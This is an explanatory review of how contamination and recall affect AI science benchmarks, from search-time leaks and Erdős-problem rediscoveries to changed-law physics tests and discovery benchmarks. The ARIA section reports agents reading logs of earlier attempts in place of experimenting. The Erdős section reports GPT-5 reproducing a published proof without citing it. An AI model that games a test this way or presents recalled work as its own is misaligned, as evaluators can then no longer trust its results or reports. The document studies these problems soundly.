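Many evaluators now let models search the web, which allows contamination even if the training data were clean. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that search repeatedly before answering. It distinguishes search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question without the answer, and pages that contain both. In one case, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch was working through a medical question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that gave the answer. It dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

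The same agent opened a page containing the answer on 24% of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% of the time just after, and its final answer was right about 95% of the time.

Finding a copy of the question without the answer did not consistently help the agent. On MedMCQA, it got only 62% of such questions right, compared with 87% overall. This is probably because it searched longer on hard questions and so found more copies of them, not because rereading the question hurt its accuracy.

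### How detection fails

The oldest detection method, text overlap, searches for long strings that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 looked for matching stretches of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this filter and several others to the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Combining all the methods removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Filtering can miss even exact copies. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training data despite its developers' efforts to filter them out, an error they have since fixed. Text overlap also requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

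Without access to the training data, an evaluator can check for memorization by giving a model part of a test item and asking for the rest. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, did this with causal graphs, diagrams showing which variables influence which. GPT-4 listed all the variables in a well-known graph about monitoring patients when given only the graph's name, "Alarm", which is hard to explain unless the model had memorized them.

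Other results of the same test are harder to interpret. GPT-4 drew every arrow of a small graph called Asia from a list of its variables, but the variables include smoking, lung cancer and X-ray results, so someone who had never seen the graph could draw many of the arrows too. Low scores are also ambiguous. For a graph called Child, GPT-4 listed the variables perfectly from the name alone, but when Srivastava and colleagues gave it a quarter of the variables, it scored only 0.11 out of 1 on listing the rest. It evidently had the list in memory but failed to produce it when prompted this way.

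Srivastava and colleagues recommend testing with graphs published after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. This rules out a verbatim copy, but a new question can still closely resemble older material. Many of the protein complexes that Škrinjar and colleagues collected after the cutoff, for example, closely resembled structures from before it. On a new graph about Alzheimer's disease, GPT-4 scored zero when asked to fill in the arrows, while a method that questions a language model step by step scored 0.54. So a zero on the completion test doesn't mean that the model knows nothing about the subject.

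Unless a model was trained only on texts from before a discovery, checking dates works best when combined with a close look at the answer. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI describes giving GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent mathematics paper about gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by repeated downhill steps. The paper proved that a certain property holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L limits how quickly the function's slope can change, and that it can fail above 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro proved that the property holds up to 1.5/L. A second version of the paper, already online, had reached 1.75/L by a quite different proof. Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web. Its weaker result also suggests that it was not copying the second version, since it would then probably have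 given the better result.

Private test sets keep the questions off the web, but an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. Outsiders also can't inspect a private set for close equivalents of public material. The MuSR experiment shows that if an organisation publishes half of its questions and keeps the rest private, training on analogues of the public half can raise scores on the private half by 20 points without any leak.

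A cold-recall audit measures what a model can reproduce, regardless of what was in its training data. The evaluator describes the variables in a problem, withholds all measurements, and asks for the standard formula. The audit may miss a formula that the model cannot recall cold but recognises once data narrow the possibilities. It can also count a derivation as recall, because the units of the variables sometimes fix the form of the formula, as they do for kinetic energy at low speeds.

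### Correcting a score

If an evaluator knows how much of a test is contaminated, simple arithmetic gives the accuracy on the rest. Let a be the overall accuracy, c the share of contaminated items, r the accuracy on those items and x the accuracy on the clean ones. Then

a = cr + (1 − c)x, and so x = (a − cr)/(1 − c)

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test, half of the items are contaminated, and it gets 95% of those right. Its accuracy on the clean half is then (0.80 − 0.5 × 0.95)/0.5 = 0.65. This estimate is sensitive to the guesses for the share of contaminated items and the model's accuracy on them. Accuracy on the clean items rises to 0.74 if only 30% of the items are contaminated, and to 0.75 if half are contaminated but the model gets just 85% of them right.

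Evaluators usually have to guess both c and r. Measuring c requires searching the training data with a method that catches paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues could do this only because Olmo 3's training data are public. Measuring r requires a list of exactly which items are contaminated. Models don't memorise everything in their training data, so r can be well below 1.

Contamination during a web search is easier to measure, because the agent leaves a record of the pages it opened. On MedMCQA, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 87% overall and 95% on the 24% of questions flagged as having a leaked answer, which works out to about 85% on the rest. It scored 72% with search turned off, so most of the benefit of searching apparently came from reading ordinary medical pages. However, the leak detector missed one leak in six when checked against human labels on another benchmark.

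The largest inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4 percentage points, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. That figure seems to include every question where a search result merely pointed to a benchmark. The agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could account for 2 points at most.

A high c doesn't necessarily mean that the score is much inflated, either. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can hardly have raised its score. But MedQA has been online for years, so the model may also have seen the answers in training, and turning off search doesn't rule that out.

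The formula gives the model's accuracy on the clean items. This equals what it would have scored on the whole test without contamination only if contaminated and clean items are equally hard. Easy CodeForces problems, for example, are more likely to have duplicates than hard ones. Suppose the model in the example above would have got 80% of the contaminated half right without any help. Its uncontaminated score on the whole test would then be 72.5%, and contamination would have added 7.5 points instead of the 15 that the corrected figure suggests. When agents find more copies of hard questions, as seems to have happened on MedMCQA, the corrected figure understates how much contamination added.

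Contamination may also raise scores on the items counted as clean. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that a typical MBPP problem has about four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They then mixed duplicates of half the MuSR puzzles into ordinary training data at that rate. In three models, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. The formula would treat that other half as uncontaminated and leave those points in the score.

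### SciLaws-Bench: recall measured task by task

Evaluators can also measure recall for each task and see how performance depends on it, instead of correcting the score. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* with SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems in six disciplines. For each problem, they gathered public data and the formulas scientists have published for it. They tested 14 models, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gave each up to 30 turns per problem to analyse data in Python before submitting a formula.

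Their audit tested whether a model could recall the published formula that best fits each problem's data. The model saw the name, units, description and typical range of every variable, but no data and no citation. It wrote the standard formula from memory five times, and another language model judged whether each attempt had the same structure as the published one, ignoring the values of fitted constants. Three matches out of five counted as recall. On a sample of 135 attempts, this judge agreed with the majority of five human experts 89% of the time.

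All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems, some but not all recalled it for 61, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas (44%), while GPT-6 recalled 34%. As a check, Huang and colleagues ran the same audit on AI Feynman, an older collection of textbook physics formulas. GPT-6 recalled 76% of those, so benchmarks built from famous equations are evidently a poor test of discovery.

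Each problem then appears in two settings. In the "real" setting, the model receives actual data and tries to predict held-out measurements better than the best published formula does. In the "parallel" setting, it investigates a simulated world that follows a published formula with new structure added. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake gains a term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel through it. The model starts with no data and chooses its own measurements, in up to ten batches. Because the researchers invented the altered laws for this benchmark, no model could have memorised them.

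| Average over the 14 models | Formula recalled by all (11 problems) | Formula recalled by none (46 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Real data: beat the published formula | 12% | 36% |
| Real data: roughly matched it | 49% | 16% |
| Real data: fell short of it | 39% | 48% |
| Altered world: recovered at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Altered world: recovered the full new law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

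In the altered worlds, memory helped models recover only the published part of the law. The Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, is an extreme case. All 14 models recovered its familiar form, but none found what the researchers had added. The 61% success rate on unrecalled problems is good evidence that models can often infer a formula from measurements, although they may have recognised some of those formulas once they saw data.

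The averages combine models with very different results. GPT-6 recovered the full new law in 42% of all altered worlds, and in 39% of those based on formulas that no model recalled. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, never recovered a full law. GPT-6 recalled about as many formulas in the audit as GPT-5.5 but was much better at finding the altered laws, so a larger store of formulas doesn't explain its lead over GPT-5.5.

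### Unfamiliar problems or weaker formulas?

Surprisingly, on real data, models beat the published formula three times as often on problems where none of them could recall it. One possible explanation is that models that can recall the standard formula submit it instead of looking for a better one. A more mundane explanation is that little-known formulas are weaker and therefore easier to beat.

Huang and colleagues' choice of problems makes the less interesting explanation plausible. They favoured topics where published laws leave room for improvement, and required only that at least one published formula for each problem beat a naive baseline. Famous formulas often leave less room. GPT-5.5 recalled the Somigliana formula, which gives gravity at each latitude on an idealised, slightly flattened Earth, and exactly tied with it. That formula is exact for such an Earth, so there was little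 to improve. On the efficiency of industrial chillers, where no model recalled the formula, GPT-5.5 scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is perfect. It therefore removed about 62% of the published formula's error within 30 turns, which suggests that the formula fitted those data rather badly.

Weaker formulas can't fully explain the results, though. If they were the only difference, models should also have fallen short less often on the unfamiliar problems. Instead, they fell short more often (48% compared with 39%) and tied less often. This fits the idea that models' answers tend to stay close to formulas they remember, which prevents some failures as well as some improvements.

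The altered worlds offer a fairer comparison because the target is a known law, so success doesn't depend on how well the published formula fits. If unfamiliarity made models better at discovery, they should have recovered more of the new laws based on formulas they couldn't recall, but they recovered the same share. The threefold difference on real data is therefore probably due more to the room for improvement in the published formulas than to any advantage of working without memory. Comparing problems whose published formulas fit equally well would show how much more.

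Beating a published formula is also weak evidence that a model has found a law. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of any model for data on how gold captures neutrons, but the formula had a second peak that is absent from the data. GPT-5.5 beat the published formula for the Keeling curve, a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, by using a cubic trend and three seasonal cycles. In the altered version of the problem, it tried an exponential, which was the right kind of formula, but submitted a quadratic.

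### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, catalogues them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, people briefly mistook the results of a literature search on this list for a series of discoveries.

The episode began with an accurate post on 12 October, in which Bubeck said GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, restated this as "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that Bloom objected, and Weil deleted the post.

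Bubeck and colleagues explained that the researchers had asked the model to search for published solutions, and it returned references. It was therefore unfair of Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, to write that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. Weil's post left out the request to search. It also relied on the word "open", which on Bloom's site means little more than that at least one professional mathematician had looked for a solution online and not found one.

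The searches were still impressive. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems, and the main work behind it is in German. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result that needed one further step, and supplied that step itself. Finding such results requires recognising that two differently worded statements are about the same mathematics.

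Another case in the same collection is a better example of retrieval passing for discovery, because the model gave no source. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant and correct proof of one half of the answer. They worked out the other half themselves, then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the full result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro for any information about the question, it named Alon's paper.

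Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. This is likely but not certain, since two people can independently find the same short, natural proof. On other attempts the model set the problem up correctly and then derived a weaker bound, which looks more like partly recalling an idea and working out the rest than like copying a text.

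*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Google DeepMind ran an agent on 700 Erdős problems marked as open in December 2025, and mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of its answers. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 50 were technically correct but missed what Erdős had meant. Of the remaining 13, eight were for problems that turned out to have solutions in the literature already, and five seemed to be new. As many as nine had seemed new before the team and outside experts searched further.

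Checking the literature took these mathematicians longer than checking the proofs. One answer had already appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were solving an Erdős problem. Another problem, number 397, was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. Feng and colleagues read the agent's reasoning logs for the rediscovered results and found no direct copying, but they accept that the solutions could have come from its training data. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". Checking a proof by computer does not rule it out, because the check only tests whether the proof is correct.

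The mistake recurred for a while. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Ten days later Barreto and his friend Liam Price had a solution to problem 728 for which nobody could find a precedent, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The argument still closely follows earlier human work, as Barreto himself stresses. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 problems from open to solved in the months after October 2025, mostly through literature search.

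Since then, AI models have produced results that retrieval cannot explain. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and there was no known counterexample to copy. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Those tools were surely in its training data, but any mathematician brings such knowledge to a problem. In August OpenAI announced ten further advances by a model called Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

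Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that for less famous problems it is often still unclear how much of a solution already existed. People also tend to announce successes but not failures, so the success rate is unknown. Epoch AI has created a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to make comparisons more systematic. Bloom's list now has 1,217 problems, 652 of which have no known solution.

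## Tests that change the wording, the numbers or the laws of physics

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on, but they can ask questions for which an answer recalled from the training data would be wrong. A changed-law test does this by setting a problem in an invented world with different laws. A model that gives the real-world answer has not followed the law in the question. First-principles reasoning also requires that surface details not affect the answer, and changing only the wording or the numbers tests this.

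### If gravity weakened more slowly

If a planet moves from one circular orbit to another four times as far from its star, its year becomes eight times as long. Under Newton's law of gravity, the period grows as the distance to the power 1.5, and 4^1.5 is 8. A model could easily have memorised this rule.

Now suppose that gravity weakened with distance as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². A planet circling at speed v accelerates towards its star at v²/r, and gravity has to supply that acceleration:

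v²/r = k/r^1.5, and so v = √k/r^0.25

where k is a constant that sets the strength of the pull. The period is the circumference of the orbit divided by the speed:

T = 2πr/v = (2π/√k) × r^1.25

At four times the distance, the year is 4^1.25 ≈ 5.66 times as long. An answer of 8 shows that the model used the remembered law, because nothing in the question leads to that answer. Other wrong answers suggest other mistakes. An answer of 4, for example, would follow from assuming that the planet keeps its old speed.

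The right answer is weaker evidence of first-principles reasoning than an 8 would be of pattern retrieval. For a force that falls as 1/r^n, the orbital period grows as r^((n+1)/2), which is a standard exercise in mechanics courses. A model could recall that formula and put in n = 1.5.

An evaluator can make recall less useful by changing a more basic law. Suppose that force produced speed instead of acceleration, so that objects moved only while a force acted on them, and only in its direction. Circular orbits would then be impossible. With inverse-square gravity, a planet at distance r from its star would move straight toward it at speed k/r² and reach it in time r³/(3k). A planet starting four times farther away would take 64 times as long, a result that no formula for orbits gives.

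### Four kinds of question

Evaluators can vary the wording and the law separately. For the orbit problem, this gives four questions:

| | Real law | Changed law |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | A planet moves to a circular orbit four times farther from its star. Answer: 8 times as long | The same, but gravity falls as 1/r^1.5. Answer: 5.66 times |
| New wording | A bead circles a post, and each doubling of the distance cuts the post's pull to a quarter. Answer: 8 times | The same, but each doubling cuts the pull to about 35%. Answer: 5.66 times |

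With enough questions of each kind, the pattern of scores says more than the average:

| Familiar wording, real law | New wording, real law | Familiar wording, changed law | New wording, changed law | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Low | The model remembers the question or a close copy |
| High | High | Low | Low | It recalls the usual formula, however the question is worded |
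| High | Low | High | Low | It follows the law once it recognises the type of problem |
| High | High | High | High | Its answers depend on the law, at least for this change |

Real results are rarely this clear. One reason is that the changed question may be more difficult, since 4^1.25 is harder to calculate than 4^1.5. Evaluators can check for this by asking for the calculation alone.

Habit can also interfere with reasoning without replacing it. A British driver in France knows which side to drive on and can explain what that means at a roundabout, but may still look the wrong way at a junction. A reminder should help a model with this kind of problem. A warning did little to help the openly available models that Ran and colleagues tested, so their problem seems to have been deeper than a lapse of attention.

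### New numbers in old problems

Two studies from 2024 did much to popularise such tests. *GSM-Symbolic* varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In one version, adding an irrelevant remark to each problem lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points in the worst case, according to Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base nine, where 5 + 6 makes 12, and models did much worse than on the usual versions. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

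Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used an even simpler problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In 60 trials, GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never, although only the numbers differed.

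The researchers also asked how many girls are in the family. That answer is M + 1 too, and models gave it reliably for every set of numbers, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. Early reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on average, but their accuracy still varied with the numbers.

We can probably learn little about newer models from this test. The problems have been public for some time, so newer models may have trained on them, and when Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on problems about Alice, it went from almost no right answers to strong scores. More recently, the frontier models in Ran and colleagues' study were almost always right when they could reason at length.

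Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave models 220 open-ended questions about how the world would differ if some fact were changed, and mapped the chain of causes in each answer. Fluent answers often had gaps in the chain or drifted away from the altered premise. So a model that handles a changed law in a one-line problem may still lose track of it in a longer answer.

### Three parallel worlds

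Zhang's own experiment, from July 2026, required models to work out an unfamiliar physics and then use it. He tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five trials per model in each of three worlds. The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language but no laws. One observation, for example, was that a block moves at its full pace from the instant a steady pull begins. Each trial had four stages:

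1. Induction: propose a small set of rules that explains all the observations.
2. Formulation: restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
3. Prediction: use the restated rules to predict new cases.
4. Review: look for errors in the earlier stages.

Every stage ran in a fresh session that contained only the final text of earlier stages, so a model could not rely on unstated reasoning. To pass a trial, the model had to succeed at induction, formulation and every prediction, and in two of the worlds its rules also had to be well organised. Zhang scored the review separately.

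| World | How it works | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Force sets a body's speed, not its acceleration | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | Heavier things fall faster, and each substance seeks its natural place | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Measured quantities shrink by 1% per second, without friction or any other cause | 0 of 15 |

With only 15 trials, these rates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for 6 of 15 runs from about 20 to 64%, and for 0 of 15 from 0 to about 20%. Decay World was probably harder, since a gap of six passes to none would occur less than 2% of the time if the worlds were equally hard and the trials independent. But comparisons between models use only five trials each. GPT-5.5 passed four of five in the Aristotelian world, which is compatible with a true rate from 38 to 96%. Zhang therefore presents the results as a description of these trials, not as a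 ranking.

The pass rates also mix physics with presentation. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. If only the physics is counted, nine of the 15 trials passed. Gemini's failures are better evidence of retrieval, because in four of five trials it used the real law, F = ma, to interpret observations that contradict it.

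In the Aristotelian world, the scoring sometimes penalised a model for knowing modern physics, whether or not the model relied on that knowledge. Zhang banned words such as "gravity" and "density", and counted a model as using a modern idea even if it named the idea only to reject it. In one trial, Claude lost credit for writing that it would not silently bring in the standard answer about a falling feather. A physicist asked to reason like Aristotle might write the same thing. Zhang also expected models to reject the idea of a vacuum, as Aristotle did, but it is hard to see how everyday observations of carts and stones would lead to that conclusion.

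The clearest sign of remembered physics came from Decay World. All 60 of the models' numerical predictions there had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong ratio, most often because the model treated energy as the thing that decays. In one of the observations, a spring's swing shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds, a loss of 1% per second. A spring's energy grows as the square of its swing, so a model that applied the 1% loss to energy would predict that the swing shrinks by only half a percent per second, to about 6 centimetres. In the F = mv world, by contrast, none of the 45 numerical predictions reverted to the real-world ratio.

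Decay World may be partly to blame, because its rule cannot hold for every measurable quantity. A pendulum's height at the end of a small swing is proportional to the square of its angle, so if the angle loses 1% per second, the height must lose about 2%. It is therefore sensible to look for one underlying quantity that decays, but doing so was still an error where the observations had already shown which quantity loses 1%.

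People make such mistakes too. In Chi and colleagues' study, the wording of two momentum problems misled a novice. Zhang did not test any people, so we don't know whether physics students would get the ratios right in Decay World. The models always got the direction right, which suggests that they had picked up part of the new law but lost it in the calculation. That looks more like interference than a complete failure to reason.

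The models were poor at detecting their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with at least one error in the physics, their review reported none.

The grading was unreliable as well. Two language models, a Claude and a GPT, judged every answer, and a human settled their disagreements. The human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes in the Aristotelian world, but sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the F = mv world. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes quoted banned words that the answer did not contain. Either judge alone would have got many verdicts wrong in at least one world, and the human check would have missed any errors on which both judges agreed.

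### What the names of variables give away

The models in Zhang's test could not run experiments. Other tests hide the law and require the model to choose what to measure, which is closer to scientific discovery.

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) kept the real laws and varied how much the model knew about the problem. It turned 97 physics problems into simulations in which a model sets the inputs, sees the output and has to find the equation in at most 100 experiments. At the first level, the model gets the full problem description. The next three levels remove first the description, then the meanings of the variables and then their names, so that at the fourth level the model sees only labels such as var_1. A model that sees "length" and "gravity" in a pendulum problem can fit the standard formula to it, but one that sees only labels has to change one input at a time and look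 for a pattern.

| Model | Solved with full description | Solved with bare labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 12% |

On the problems they solved, Gemini and o4-mini also ran two to three times as many experiments when they had only labels. Neither model solved problems with ten or more variables without the full description.

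A model needs the full description to derive the equation as well as to recall it, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure how much success came from retrieval. A model told that a weight hangs on a spring can recall the spring formula or derive it from Newton's laws, and without the description it can do neither. PhysGym therefore measures how much models rely on prior knowledge, whether for recall or derivation. In some cases, a model solved a problem with less information but failed it with more. Chance may explain part of this, but a description can also suggest the wrong formula.

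*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) also changes the laws, with 324 tasks based on altered versions of standard laws from 12 areas of physics. Each area has three levels of difficulty for the equation, three altered versions and three levels of complexity for the system around it, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which used the benchmark on newer models. In the simplest tasks, a model measures the altered law directly. In the more complex ones, the law is part of a larger system, and the model has to work backwards through other, known equations to find it.

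GPT-5 was the best model in the original tests. It found the right form of the law in 75.9% of all tasks but in only 40.3% of those with complex systems, according to *NewtonBench*, Paper Notes' summary of the work. Small amounts of measurement noise also reduced success sharply. Remembered formulas cannot explain the successes, since the usual law is wrong in every task. But a skilled solver could still start from the usual law and adjust an exponent, which is much easier than finding a law without a formula to start from.

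Letting the stronger models run code sometimes made them worse. Zheng and colleagues found that these models stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that fitted fairly well. In SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues similarly found that models often produced a better law than the one they submitted.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds, including some with hidden particles, a force that regularly reverses direction, or a steady drift through space. An agent has up to 16 rounds to place test particles and see noisy measurements of where they go. It is told that the laws may differ from ours but gets no hint of how. At the end, it submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion.

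To pass, the program's squared error on new particles must be below 10% of the variation in their paths, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by experts. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanations. The researchers tested 11 models, and two were far ahead of the others:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds passed on one attempt | 26.4% | 21.7% |
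| Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | 50.0% | 36.4% |
| Average explanation score | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Typical prediction error (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

If all the worlds had been equally hard for Claude, a 26.4% chance of passing each attempt would have led to at least one pass in 78% of them. Instead, all its passes came from 11 of the 22 worlds. More attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped much in the other 11.

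GPT-5.5 made the best predictions but did not have the highest explanation score. The trend across rounds is more informative than the difference in average explanation scores, which is within the margin of error. With only two, four or eight rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations were better than Claude's. They stopped improving after four rounds, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Claude's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues infer that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers, whereas Claude is more likely to change the law.

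Tuning can work well because a wrong law with adjustable constants may fit closely over the distances tested. One world is unusual only in that attraction fades more slowly with distance than an inverse-square force. Another model, Qwen3.5, submitted an inverse-square law with a fitted strength for this world. Its predictions were excellent, with an average squared error of 0.0005, but it missed the slower fading, and its explanation scored 5 out of 10. Vafa and colleagues likewise found that their orbit network predicted well without the correct law, though Qwen3.5 stated its wrong law openly.

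A model can also choose the wrong law but reason correctly from it. In a world where the attraction falls off exponentially with distance, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a force proportional to 1/r^1.5 and added that orbital periods would grow as r^1.25. The law was wrong, but the periods do follow from it, and they match the calculation for the altered planet. A single score for the whole task would not show that the model got the law wrong and the deduction right.

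In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five programs had the right law but broke down when a test particle passed straight through the centre, where the force becomes infinite. Such errors matter for a working scientist, but they don't show that the model failed to find the law.

To see whether the choice of experiments mattered, the researchers also had a computer pick the particles' starting positions at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with experiments they had chosen themselves, and Claude benefited more. This is evidence that they did more than match formulas to whatever data they got. The openly available models did about as well either way, so they made little use of the freedom to choose.

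Two of Claude's attempts in the same world show how the choice of measurements can affect which law it finds. The force in that world switches between attraction and repulsion. In one attempt, Claude noticed that the particles' velocities went back and forth, measured for longer, and found the cycle. In the other, it guessed early on that the force was a steady 1/r attraction. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, during which the force hardly changes, and became confident in the wrong law.

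A common objection to such tests is that their invented worlds are made of known parts. Physicists have already studied nearly all the forces in *DiscoverPhysics*, and Wiemann and colleagues accept that the worlds are unusual rather than truly novel. Claude solved one of them by recognising the textbook form of gravity in two dimensions. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can choose and combine known ideas to fit new evidence, but gives little evidence of whether it can invent new ones.

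The worlds were still hard even though their parts were familiar. One world had ten hidden sources of attraction, much like dark matter, one of the best-known ideas in astronomy. Neither of the two leading models ever proposed that hidden sources existed. In one attempt, Claude measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, but attributed it to noise and chaotic motion instead of retrieving the idea of dark matter.

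### Several hidden rules at once

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) extended the approach beyond physics. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at the British government research funder ARIA, built five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. The agent has up to 24 hours to experiment before submitting its theory.

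GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in chemistry. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five. Since the same model could find every rule in one world and about half in another, a single number for "discovery ability" would be misleading.

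The scoring is also lenient because it takes the best of three runs and does not penalise a model for adding false rules to its theory. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge the lack of a penalty and plan to add one.

In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of earlier attempts and used the results instead of experimenting, so their access to the logs was blocked. Inventing a new law thus prevents recall from training data, but not retrieval during the test. ARIA also warns that if language models help design the hidden worlds, those worlds may contain the kinds of rules that language models can easily guess.

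Newer models have become very good at finding the rules of unfamiliar games. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and it wrote down the games' mechanics as compact logical rules. This is strong evidence that current models can learn rules they have never seen. However, a player needs to find only enough of the rules to win, and always knows that there are rules to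 find.

### Noticing that a law has changed

Scientists often get no warning that a familiar law doesn't hold. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics differed from the real one. For example, two balls might rise together whenever they came close to each other. The models could push, throw and move things, and build tools such as pendulums and scales.

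GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did. In one scene, a force drives a red ball north but stops acting for a while after any push. When the ball unexpectedly started moving, Astra dropped its planned test and investigated until it found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash carried on with its plan after a similar restart.

Astra's success rate rose to only 28.6% (12 of 42 runs) when it was told that the laws might differ and given a clue about the scene, so failing to notice the change was not its main difficulty. It often found part of a law, for instance that two red balls attract each other, without checking how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. When it could not build tools, it succeeded in 2 of 42 runs.

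The contrast with the other models is less certain than it looks. Astra made 7 discoveries, and Claude Opus 5 also identified the law correctly in 7 runs, but the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, ruled that none of Claude's reports had enough experimental support. It accepted the support in 41 of Astra's 42 reports. GPT-6.1 Sol is another OpenAI model, and Zhang's experience with two judges suggests that a second judge could change the result considerably.

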